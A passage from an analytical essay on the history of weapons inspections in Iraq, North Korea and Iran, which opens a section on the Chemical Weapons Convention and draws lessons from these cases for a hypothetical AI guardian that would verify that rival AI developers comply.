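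UNSCOM then checked the quantities much as a nuclear inspector would. It found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes unaccounted for. Iraq claimed that it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of them, along with the paperwork, after the war. Nobody had sent those hospitals replacements, although Iraq still had tonnes of the same medium in good condition. Iraq produced some delivery documents but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

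UNSCOM concluded in April 1995 that there was a high risk that Iraq had used the growth medium to make weapons. On 1 July, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had produced two agents in quantity at Al Hakam. According to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, Nasir Hindawi, a former head of the programme, said in 2003 that he had been ordered to describe the plant as peaceful but that "the inspectors were not fooled". However, the 1994 inspection team evidently was fooled, at least for a time.

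The accounting worked partly because Iraq had bought the medium abroad, in a quantity it could not explain away. It also helped that Iraq wanted the embargo lifted, and UNSCOM had told the Security Council in June that the biological programme was the main thing still undisclosed. A guardian could account for chips in a similar way if rivals had to buy them from suppliers who kept records, but a rival that made its own would leave much less evidence. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that sanctions had led Iraq to decide during the 1990s to make its own growth medium.

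### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

The July admission was partial. Iraq denied having put any of the agents into weapons, and repeated the denial in a formal declaration on 4 August. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production figures it gave to account for the missing medium.

Three days later Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Iraq's leaders evidently expected him to talk. On 17 August they told Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, to disregard the new declaration, and admitted that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin, a poison made by a fungus. Iraq had deployed these weapons at four locations during the Gulf War. The officials claimed that Kamel had hidden all this from the rest of the government.

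On 20 August Ekeus complained publicly that he still had not received any documents. An Iraqi general then suggested that he stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus's team found boxes of records totalling more than half a million pages, along with microfiches, videotapes and banned components. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear programme. According to Iraq's new account, Al Hakam had made about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990 alone.

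Kamel's defection exposed the size of the biological programme, whose existence Iraq had admitted five weeks earlier. It also exposed errors in work that UNSCOM thought it had almost finished. In June Ekeus had reported that Iraq had met most of its obligations on chemical weapons and missiles. Iraq had claimed that its work on VX, a highly lethal nerve agent, lasted from 1987 to 1988 and never went beyond the laboratory. UNSCOM concluded from the new evidence that the work had run from 1985 to the end of 1990 and had reached industrial scale.

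In its last full report, UNSCOM acknowledged that Iraq had very substantially misled it for four years, and that its favourable conclusions had generally rested on taking Iraq's declarations at face value. The Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors to the UN, Türk and van Walsum (1999), circulated the report as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*. UNSCOM had almost unlimited access, so restricted access cannot explain its failures.

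Tucker describes the Iraqi method as "cheat and retreat". Officials tried to work out what the inspectors knew, declared that much, and swore each time that the declaration was complete. Iraq's declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments because Iraq was telling the inspectors what they already knew. A match between the two was therefore poor evidence that either was complete. An AI inspector, however intelligent, could make the same mistake if its questions revealed what it knew.

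UNSCOM blew up Al Hakam in June 1996.

### How American intelligence used the inspectors

As Tucker points out, a right to inspect anywhere is useful only to inspectors who know where to go. UNSCOM had no spies or satellites of its own, so it depended on governments for information. A few shared satellite photographs and defectors' reports, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Governments also lent it inspectors, many of them from defence laboratories or intelligence agencies. Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekeus in 1997, told Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that he took it for granted that these inspectors briefed their governments when they went home.

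After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM tried to catch Iraqi security units in the act of hiding evidence, which they were moving around the country ahead of inspections. According to *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), UNSCOM began listening to the units' radios and mobile phones in February 1996, using equipment from the United States and help from British and Israeli analysts. Its inspectors had until then mainly monitored sites and equipment, and they added eavesdropping because ordinary inspection was not finding what Iraq had hidden.

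The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so intercepts that might lead inspectors to a truckload of documents might also reveal where he was. Ritter, who led the work against Iraqi concealment, said his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. He also said that the United States took over the eavesdropping in April 1998, with Butler's approval, and had not given UNSCOM a single briefing on the results by the time Ritter resigned in August. Butler called the claim that he had handed over control "completely false".

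*The Boston Globe* and *The Washington Post* broke the story on 6 January 1999, and the Clinton administration confirmed part of it. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, officials said that the United States had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request, given Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, any information relevant to disarmament, and kept the rest. The officials blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to protect its weapons and its ruler.

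A more damaging report followed in March, when the *Post* wrote that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had used them to intercept Iraqi military communications. Unlike the earlier operation, this one was unknown to UNSCOM and had nothing to do with banned weapons, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The White House would not discuss the allegation that it had kept the operation secret from UNSCOM. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, its spokesman told reporters that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used towards changing the regime.

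Butler and Ekeus both denied knowing about the antennas. In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, an interview with Scoblic (1999), Butler allowed that someone might have added "an extra circuit" to the equipment. He also said he knew of staff from other countries who leaked information to their governments. Ekeus went further in 2002, when, according to The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors*, he accused the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspections for their own ends, including tracking Saddam's movements. The listening operation that UNSCOM requested is well established. The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker, since it comes mainly from unnamed officials, but Ekeus's later comments make the claim more plausible.

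### The end of UNSCOM

The reports came too late to have caused Iraq's break with UNSCOM. Iraq had already stopped inspections on 5 August 1998, and on 31 October it stopped monitoring too, after the Security Council offered a review of Iraq's compliance but no automatic end to sanctions. In November, Iraq let the inspectors return under threat of attack, then blocked some of their visits, including one to the headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath party. Butler reported that Iraq had not kept its promise to cooperate.

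On 16 December the United States and Britain began 70 hours of air and missile strikes. Many of the targets belonged to the organisations that UNSCOM had been eavesdropping on. Lynch found it unclear whether the intercepts had helped to select the targets, and Butler doubted it. Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq* reports that when President Clinton announced the strikes, he repeated that the best way to end the Iraqi threat was a new Iraqi government. If Saddam believed that Washington would try to remove him whether or not he disarmed, he had less reason to be honest with the inspectors.

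Iraq declared UNSCOM's mission over. It had long accused inspectors of spying, and the newspaper reports supported the accusation while the Security Council was deciding what to do next. Russia and China called for Butler's removal, and France wanted inspectors who were not on loan from governments, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). Butler left at the end of June. Late in 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Iraq kept out for almost three years. The spying therefore probably did more to prevent UNSCOM's return than to cause its expulsion.

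UNSCOM could at least have refused the help. Butler says he turned down some proposals because they might have compromised UNSCOM's integrity. An acknowledged guardian would presumably gather its own intelligence, so the parties it inspected would have to trust it to ignore whatever it learned about their politics and their leaders' security.

### The inspectors return

Iraq accepted inspectors again in November 2002, under threat of an American invasion. Security Council Resolution 1441 gave them immediate and unrestricted access to every site and the right to interview Iraqis abroad with no official present (Washington File 2002). UNMOVIC began work on 27 November under Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. In just under four months it found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

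The inspectors did deal well with one clear violation, which again involved something Iraq had declared. Iraq's new declaration in December 2002 gave details of a missile called the Al Samud II. In February 2003, after a panel of experts had examined the design, the UN banned the missile and ordered its destruction, which was still going on when the inspectors withdrew in March.

The absence of any other finds did not settle the matter, because UNMOVIC had inherited a list of unanswered questions. Its starting point was a pair of earlier documents on unresolved issues, one of them UNSCOM's report of January 1999. Among the items in that report were:

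- 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, which Iraq said it had lost after the Gulf War. Inspectors had found a dozen other mustard shells at an old storage site, and the contents were still at least 94 per cent pure after seven years.
- About 500 aerial bombs of a type that Iraq had used for both chemical and biological agents. Iraq said it had destroyed them, but their remains were in too poor a state to count.
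- About 50 conventional missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed, of which nobody had found any remains.
- Some 6,000 chemical bombs that Iraq claimed to have used in the 1980s. In July 1998 inspectors found a document suggesting that it had not used them. Iraq took the document from the chief inspector and refused to return it.

Each of these figures was a gap between what Iraq had said and what inspectors could confirm, and none proved that Iraq still had a weapon. American intelligence agencies nevertheless judged that Iraq had kept such weapons, and a US-led coalition invaded in March 2003, partly on those grounds.

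The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with access to captured documents and officials. David Kay, the group's first head, reported in October 2003 that it had not found the weapons, and in 2005 an American commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" (Åke Sellström, a former chief inspector for UNSCOM, in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*).

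Duelfer, who had been Butler's deputy at UNSCOM, took over from Kay and wrote the group's final report as Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence (2004). The group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any of its long-range Scud-type missiles after 1991, and no direct evidence that it had made anthrax after that year. It did find plans or designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, none of which had reached production. Inspectors and sanctions had apparently removed most of Iraq's weapons, but the group judged that Saddam still meant to rebuild his long-range missile force.

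A guardian could make the same mistake as the intelligence agencies in 2003. Missing a rival would be worse for the world than a false alarm, but a guardian that treated every gap in a declaration as a hidden project would eventually attack people who had nothing to hide.

### Why absence was so hard to prove

An unsuccessful search is only good evidence of absence if it would probably have found the thing. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of a hidden stock at *p*, and thinks that inspectors would find the stock with probability *d* if it existed. If they find nothing, the probability that it exists becomes:

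*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

If an analyst is 80 per cent sure that a state is hiding a large weapons factory, and inspectors would find such a factory nine times in ten, a search that finds nothing reduces the probability to 29 per cent. If the analyst instead suspects a few missile warheads, which inspectors would find only twice in ten, the probability is still 76 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but Iraq was much closer to the second case. Sellström writes that a handful of Scuds carrying VX or dried anthrax would have been militarily significant, so inspectors had to look for very small things. He concludes that UNSCOM was never in a position to guarantee that Iraq had disarmed.

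Iraq's conduct made the problem much worse. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed large quantities of banned weapons, although the ceasefire terms required supervision, and it hid this until March 1992. Iraq said that the order to destroy the biological weapons was oral and that nobody could remember the date. In August 1995 Iraqi officials showed inspectors where they had supposedly destroyed the biological warheads, then changed their story and could not identify the site with any certainty.

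Iraq also lied about what it had destroyed. It declared 89 missiles when the true number was 83, apparently to hide tests and its attempts to build its own missiles. It said that its special warheads had never contained chemical agents, but laboratories found traces of what appeared to be decomposed VX on fragments inspectors had dug up. Iraq seems to have told the truth about the main point, that the missiles and warheads were gone. But so many of the details were false that a careful inspector had good reason to doubt that too.

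Some evidence pointed the other way. In early 2003 *Newsweek* reported that Kamel himself had said Iraq had destroyed its weapons, according to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds*. The American and British governments kept citing him as a witness to the threat. Sellström thinks Western intelligence agencies had by then lost their objectivity, influenced by the West's ambition to topple Saddam.

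A guardian's founders could avoid part of this problem by forbidding parties to destroy regulated equipment without a witness. This would matter more for software than it did for missiles, because someone who deletes a dangerous AI model leaves no fragments to dig up and cannot easily show that no copy survives.

They would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, reasonably, because Iraq controlled most of the information. But if the inspected party has to prove that it has disarmed, a party that has disarmed but lost its records may never be able to do so. Iraq still had some of its records, since it repeatedly produced documents that it had claimed no longer existed. But UNSCOM could not tell which of the remaining gaps were due to concealment and which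 to bad bookkeeping.

Saddam also had a reason to leave some doubt. After American troops captured him, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. A ruler who thinks his enemies' uncertainty protects him has little reason to demonstrate his honesty. By the time Iraq readmitted the inspectors and told them it had no such weapons, it had been making false declarations for eleven years and had few records to support the claim.

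## North Korea and Iran: violations found, access withdrawn

Iraq had to admit UNSCOM because it had lost a war. Most states accept inspectors by signing a treaty, and can later stall, expel the inspectors or leave the treaty. North Korea did all three between 1993 and 2003, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Iran has stayed in the NPT, but since June 2025 it has kept inspectors away from a stock of uranium close to weapons grade. Inspectors had found evidence of undeclared nuclear work in both countries, which they had failed to do in Iraq before 1991.

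### How samples contradicted North Korea's declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. That May it sent the IAEA its first declaration, which listed about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity. North Korea said technicians at the Yongbyon nuclear centre had extracted all of it in one batch, using damaged fuel rods from a small reactor there.

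Reprocessing produces plutonium and liquid waste that retains traces of it. Inspectors sampled both, and took swipe samples from the sealed boxes in which staff had handled the plutonium.

The wipes allowed them to date each separation. Reactor plutonium contains plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium that has built up, which resets the clock. If a sample contains *r* atoms of americium for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is:

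*t* = 14.3 × log₂(1 + *r*) years

A year after separation there are about 5 americium atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. The dust from the boxes gave at least three separation dates, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, whereas a single batch would have given only one.

The inspectors also compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is the heavier isotope plutonium-240, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have the same share. The North Korean samples did not match, so they had to come from different fuel. That meant there was more plutonium somewhere from the fuel that left this waste, and more waste from the fuel that yielded this plutonium.

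This showed that the declaration was incomplete, but not by how much. Inspectors could have worked that out from the missing waste, whose radioactivity would show how much fuel North Korea had dissolved. American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like undeclared waste stores, one of which North Korea had apparently hidden under soil and trees. North Korea said both were military sites with no nuclear purpose.

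The agency had reached this point within a year, mostly with its own samples from a declared site. To find the missing material, it needed American photographs and then permission to dig. In the PNNL interviews, Richard Hooper, who managed the reform of safeguards in the 1990s, counts North Korea, Iraq and South Africa among the cases that shaped the reform.

### The refused inspection and the postponed one

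In February 1993 Hans Blix asked for a special inspection of the two sites. The agency had never before demanded one against a state's wishes. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council.

The Council passed a resolution in May that called on North Korea to comply but set no penalty. China, which could veto sanctions, opposed them. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. It did not admit inspectors to the two sites.

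A year later North Korea destroyed the best remaining evidence. The reactor held about 8,000 fuel rods. If the rods dated from its startup in 1986, they would have shown eight years of use, but if North Korea had secretly replaced the core in 1989, they would have shown only about five. Inspectors wanted to set aside selected rods from known positions in the core. In May and June 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor quickly, without keeping track of where each rod came from, and the agency told the Security Council that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history.

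The American government considered bombing Yongbyon, but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would hit Seoul. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang instead, and in October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors it was building. In return it would get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors less suited to making bomb material.

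The deal postponed the special inspection. North Korea did not have to satisfy the agency about its 1992 declaration until much of the first new reactor was complete, before the key nuclear parts arrived. Builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. So for eight years inspectors lived at Yongbyon and confirmed that the declared plants were idle, while the original question about the missing plutonium remained unanswered.

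In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, and said North Korean officials had admitted it. North Korea later denied this. The oil shipments stopped in November. In December North Korea broke the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and on 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day. It then reprocessed the 8,000 rods, which contained perhaps 25 kg of plutonium, or about three significant quantities. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council again that February, but the Council took no action. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme.

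### Whether the response failed

More than 13 years passed between the refused inspection and the test, so by most standards detection came early enough for governments to respond, but they did not prevent the bomb. North Korea is broadly a case in which detection succeeded and the response failed, although detection worked less well, and the response slightly better, than that summary implies.

The agency detected that North Korea's declaration was false but never learned how much plutonium the country had concealed. American estimates at the time ranged up to enough for one or two bombs. If North Korea had that much, the violation was already militarily significant when inspectors discovered it, too late to meet Nitze's test, which requires discovery in time to deny the violator any benefit. Inspectors also never found the enrichment programme. North Korea itself revealed a centrifuge plant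 at Yongbyon in November 2010 by showing it to a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker.

The freeze delayed the program somewhat. It kept the reactor idle for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But the 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in canisters at Yongbyon, so North Korea had only to expel the inspectors and restart the reprocessing plant to extract their plutonium.

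An AI guardian whose founders let it detect rivals but left the response to a council of governments could end up in the same position. It might have conclusive evidence against a rival that a council member was using its veto to protect. A freeze that let the rival keep its chips would also be fragile, for the same reason the canisters were.

### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

Outsiders exposed both of Iran's main enrichment plants. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington about a secret site near the town of Natanz, which it described as a fuel factory. Independent analysts later used satellite photographs to identify the site as a centrifuge plant, and the head of the IAEA saw centrifuges there when he visited in February 2003. The council credited its own sources in Iran, but many observers suspect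 that a foreign intelligence service supplied the information.

Iran had a legal defence for the secrecy. It had not yet accepted the 1992 rule on early notice, so it owed the agency a facility's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Iran accepted the rule in 2003 and renounced it in 2007, though the agency held that no state could withdraw from it unilaterally.

In September 2009 Iran told the agency in a short letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site for some time. The plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. The Americans pointed out that this was far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about a bomb a year. Western officials believed Iran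 had disclosed the plant because it had learned they already knew about it.

Environmental sampling could not have found either plant, because neither had yet enriched any uranium. It worked better at a site that had already operated, a Tehran workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling there for months and renovated the building before inspectors could take samples. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop.

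### The terms of the 2015 deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and more inspection than the NPT requires, and in return the other countries lifted sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and that the limits would lengthen this "breakout time" to about a year.

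| What Iran accepted | For how long |
|---|---|
| A stock of at most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Daily access for inspectors to the Natanz plant | 15 years |
| Monitoring of the manufacture of centrifuge rotors and bellows | 20 years |
| Monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. At the enrichment plants, instruments measured the enrichment level continuously and electronic seals reported whether anyone had opened them.

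The longest terms in the table cover uranium and centrifuges, both of which a secret enrichment plant needs. If inspectors account for every tonne of ore and every rotor, a builder has to hide a mine and a workshop as well as the plant. This makes an incomplete declaration much harder to sustain, though it doesn't prove that a declaration is complete. A guardian could monitor chip factories in a similar way, which would reduce its need to search every building that might house a data centre.

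The JCPOA also set a time limit for disputes over undeclared sites. The agency had to give Iran its reasons and ask for an explanation. If the explanation did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the two sides had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, a commission of the eight participants, including Iran and the European Union, had seven days to decide what Iran must do. Five votes were enough, so the Western members could win without Russia or China. Iran then had three days to comply. The three periods totaled 24 days.

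Critics objected that a state could remove the evidence of cheating in 24 days. The Kalaye case suggests that removing uranium is difficult even in several months. The objection is stronger for work that involves no nuclear material, such as testing explosives or modelling a warhead on a computer. It would be stronger still for AI, since someone could erase a model in minutes and remove the machines in days.

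If Iran seriously broke the deal, any of the powers could ask the Security Council to restore UN sanctions. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. This was in effect a red light procedure for sanctions, so a veto could no longer protect Iran from them.

The agency reported every few months after the deal took effect in January 2016, and found that Iran kept within the deal's main limits. Iran twice slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors use, and sent the excess abroad. In May 2018, the day after President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, the agency's head said that Iran was implementing its commitments.

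The agency was much less definite about undeclared activity. Crisis Group quotes Rafael Grossi, who later headed the agency, telling the board that it "continues to verify the non-diversion of nuclear material declared by Iran", while its evaluations of whether anything was undeclared "continue". The agency never drew the broader conclusion for Iran, even under the most intrusive inspection that any state had accepted in peacetime.

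### Losing track, 2021 to 2025

Iran stayed within the limits for a year after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal. In mid-2019 it began to exceed them in steps that it announced and inspectors measured. It let inspectors keep their extra powers until 23 February 2021, more than two years after the United States had reimposed sanctions. Iran's parliament had passed a law in December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, that required the government to end those powers unless Iran received sanctions relief.

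The agency then lost access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. Its cameras kept recording under a temporary arrangement, but Iran never handed over the recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed the equipment. IAEA (2025) concludes that the agency lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's centrifuges, rotors, heavy water and ore concentrate, and that this knowledge cannot be restored.

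Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it. Once a seal breaks or a camera stops recording, inspectors can no longer rely on their last measurement. They can measure uranium again, but they may have no way to re-establish the number of centrifuges, because they can count only the machines a state shows them and have no record of how many it made during the gap.

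A separate dispute concerned old undeclared sites. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse, and inspectors followed leads to several sites. In 2020 Iran refused access to two of them for months before agreeing in late August. Nobody used the 24-day procedure. Inspectors took samples under the Additional Protocol, found traces of uranium, and received no explanation they considered credible.

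On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because of its "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

### The strikes and the missing uranium

The Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

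The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives the last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, 9,874.9 kg on the day the attacks began. That was nearly 50 times what the JCPOA had allowed. It included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the IAEA estimated the remaining 8 kg from the plants' operating records.

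By the standard measure of enrichment effort, uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already had roughly 99 per cent of the work needed to make it weapon-grade. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, and weapon-grade uranium, at 90 per cent, has one for every nine. If all 440.9 kg was at the full 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

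The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material (Reuters, 2025). By mid-November 2026, 17 months had passed without one. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA could no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of the stock, or the number of centrifuges. It also could not confirm that enrichment had stopped. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials say enrichment has stopped because of damage from the 2025 strikes. It also considers it likely that the 60 per cent uranium survived the strikes.

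Even if inspectors returned with full access, they might not be able to account for all of Iran's uranium. If they recovered 400 kg of the material enriched to 60 per cent and Iran said that bombs had destroyed or scattered the rest, the missing material would be less than a tenth of the stock but almost one significant quantity. Inspectors would then have much the same difficulty as UNSCOM had with the weapons that Iraq destroyed without witnesses, although in Iran foreign aircraft would have caused the destruction.

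Negotiators tried twice to bring the inspectors back. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for visiting all declared sites. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its remaining verification work. The strikes lasted until an April ceasefire and did less damage to nuclear sites than those of 2025. The agency used commercial satellite images to identify damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor.

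In June the two governments signed a memorandum that opened 60 days of talks. Grossi expected inspections to follow, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But fighting resumed within weeks. On 18 July Iran said it had stopped carrying out its obligations under the memorandum, and the talks ended in August without a settlement, as Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records.

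By then the board had also taken more than a year to act on its own finding. The IAEA's statute requires the board to report a breach to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists a series of meetings at which the board put this off to give Iran more time. The board voted to do so on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council had little left to threaten Iran with, because Britain, France and Germany had already used the JCPOA's procedure to bring back UN sanctions in September 2025, and Russia and China do not recognise their return.

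Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025. In November 2026 the agency told member states that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex where Iran also stored much of its most highly enriched uranium. In February the agency had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance in satellite images, but it could not tell from them what the vehicles were carrying.

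### Iran's case for refusing

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, argues that Iran has not suspended its obligations but cannot perform them in wartime. He cites the articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances, and points out that the agency withdrew its own inspectors because Iran was unsafe. He blames the attacks for the loss of continuity of knowledge, and says that in 25 years the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram".

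Some of this is persuasive. Inspectors were measuring the enriched uranium until the bombing began, so the attacks did break that record. But the centrifuge record was lost earlier. *To Police Any New Nuclear Deal, IAEA Access Is Needed* (2026), from FDD, a Washington institute that opposed the JCPOA, dates the first monitoring gaps to 2021, and the IAEA's own reports support this. The claim about diversion addresses whether Iran's declarations were correct, but the board's June 2025 finding concerned whether they were complete.

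The argument that inspections are too dangerous is also weaker than it looks. Iran let inspectors into Bushehr in early June 2026, after reporting four attacks on that site. Bushehr was also the only site inspected in the quarter before the board's November meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The four Western governments say Grossi has repeatedly made clear that no technical obstacle prevents visits to the bombed plants. Iran may still have good reason to think that those plants, unlike Bushehr, would be targeted again.

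Iran's more serious charge is that inspection helps its enemies choose what to bomb. In November 2026 it told member states that the United States sits on the agency's board and would inevitably learn what inspectors found, with no guarantee that it would not use the information for further attacks. Iran is objecting to the ordinary route by which findings reach governments, not alleging a hidden antenna like the one in the reports about UNSCOM.

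The agency must keep confidential what its inspectors learn. It has answered Iran's security objections by saying that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it "under any circumstances". Grossi also told the board on the first day of the 2025 attacks that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and the agency says the Cairo procedures took Iran's concerns into account. These responses address whether Iran may refuse inspectors, but they do not guarantee what a board member will do with the inspectors' findings.

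The attackers did not need inspectors to find Natanz or Fordow, which exiles and Western intelligence had exposed years earlier. Inspectors' reports could still help them choose where to strike. In its June 2026 report, the agency named the tunnel complex where Iran stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent and mentioned the traffic at the entrance. It made the report public within a week. An inspectorate that reports to governments can hardly avoid giving this kind of help if some of those governments are at war with the country it inspects. A guardian that both inspected and used force would make the problem worse, because every honest declaration would go straight to the party that might attack.

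### Two readings of the Iranian record

Defenders can point to how much the inspections revealed. Iraq had concealed a programme employing thousands of people, but from 2016 to 2021 inspectors could follow Iran's uranium from ore to enriched gas and count its centrifuges as it made them. Even after Iran cut back their access, they had verified about 98 per cent of its most dangerous material by the day the bombing began. Governments knew when Iran exceeded each limit and by how much. This continued for nearly three years after the Americans left the deal, so Iran kept to the inspection terms for much longer than one would expect if it had treated them purely as a transaction.

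Sceptics reply that Iran treated access as something to trade, offering extra inspection in return for sanctions relief and withdrawing it when the relief did not come. It withheld camera recordings as leverage, ended the Cairo agreement after a hostile vote, and let the prospect of inspections in mid-2026 lapse along with the talks. It never gave inspectors a right that survived a serious dispute. On this reading, the 20- and 25-year terms in the JCPOA meant little, since the monitoring lasted about five years.

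Both accounts fit the evidence, and they differ mainly on how long knowledge stays useful after inspectors leave. The 2021 figures for centrifuge production are of little use in estimating how many centrifuges Iran has now. The uranium figure remains more useful, because Iran cannot have much more 60 per cent material than it had in June 2025 unless it has secretly built or repaired an enrichment plant. But 440.9 kg is already enough for about ten bombs, and the figure does not show where the uranium is.

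A guardian would have less time to deal with this problem if rivals could move chips or copy software in days. It would need either access rights that did not depend on continually exchanging favours, or a way to respond before its last good inspection went out of date. Bombing has provided neither in Iran. It damaged the plants that inspectors could see and ended their access to the uranium. In November 2026 the agency was asking Iran for no more than "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

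## The Chemical Weapons Convention: the challenge inspection nobody has requested

In 2020 Iran kept nuclear inspectors out of two suspected sites for months. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, a state in Iran's position would have had five days to admit inspectors. Any of the convention's 193 members can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse.

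No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) records that none had done so in the first 22 years. Trapp is a former official of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. No later request seems to have become public by late 2026. A secret request is unlikely, because each request goes to the 41 governments on the OPCW's Executive Council and the final report goes to every member.

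### Routine inspection and the declared stocks

The convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. A new member declares any weapons it has, the factories that made them, and the parts of its chemical industry that handle chemicals of concern.

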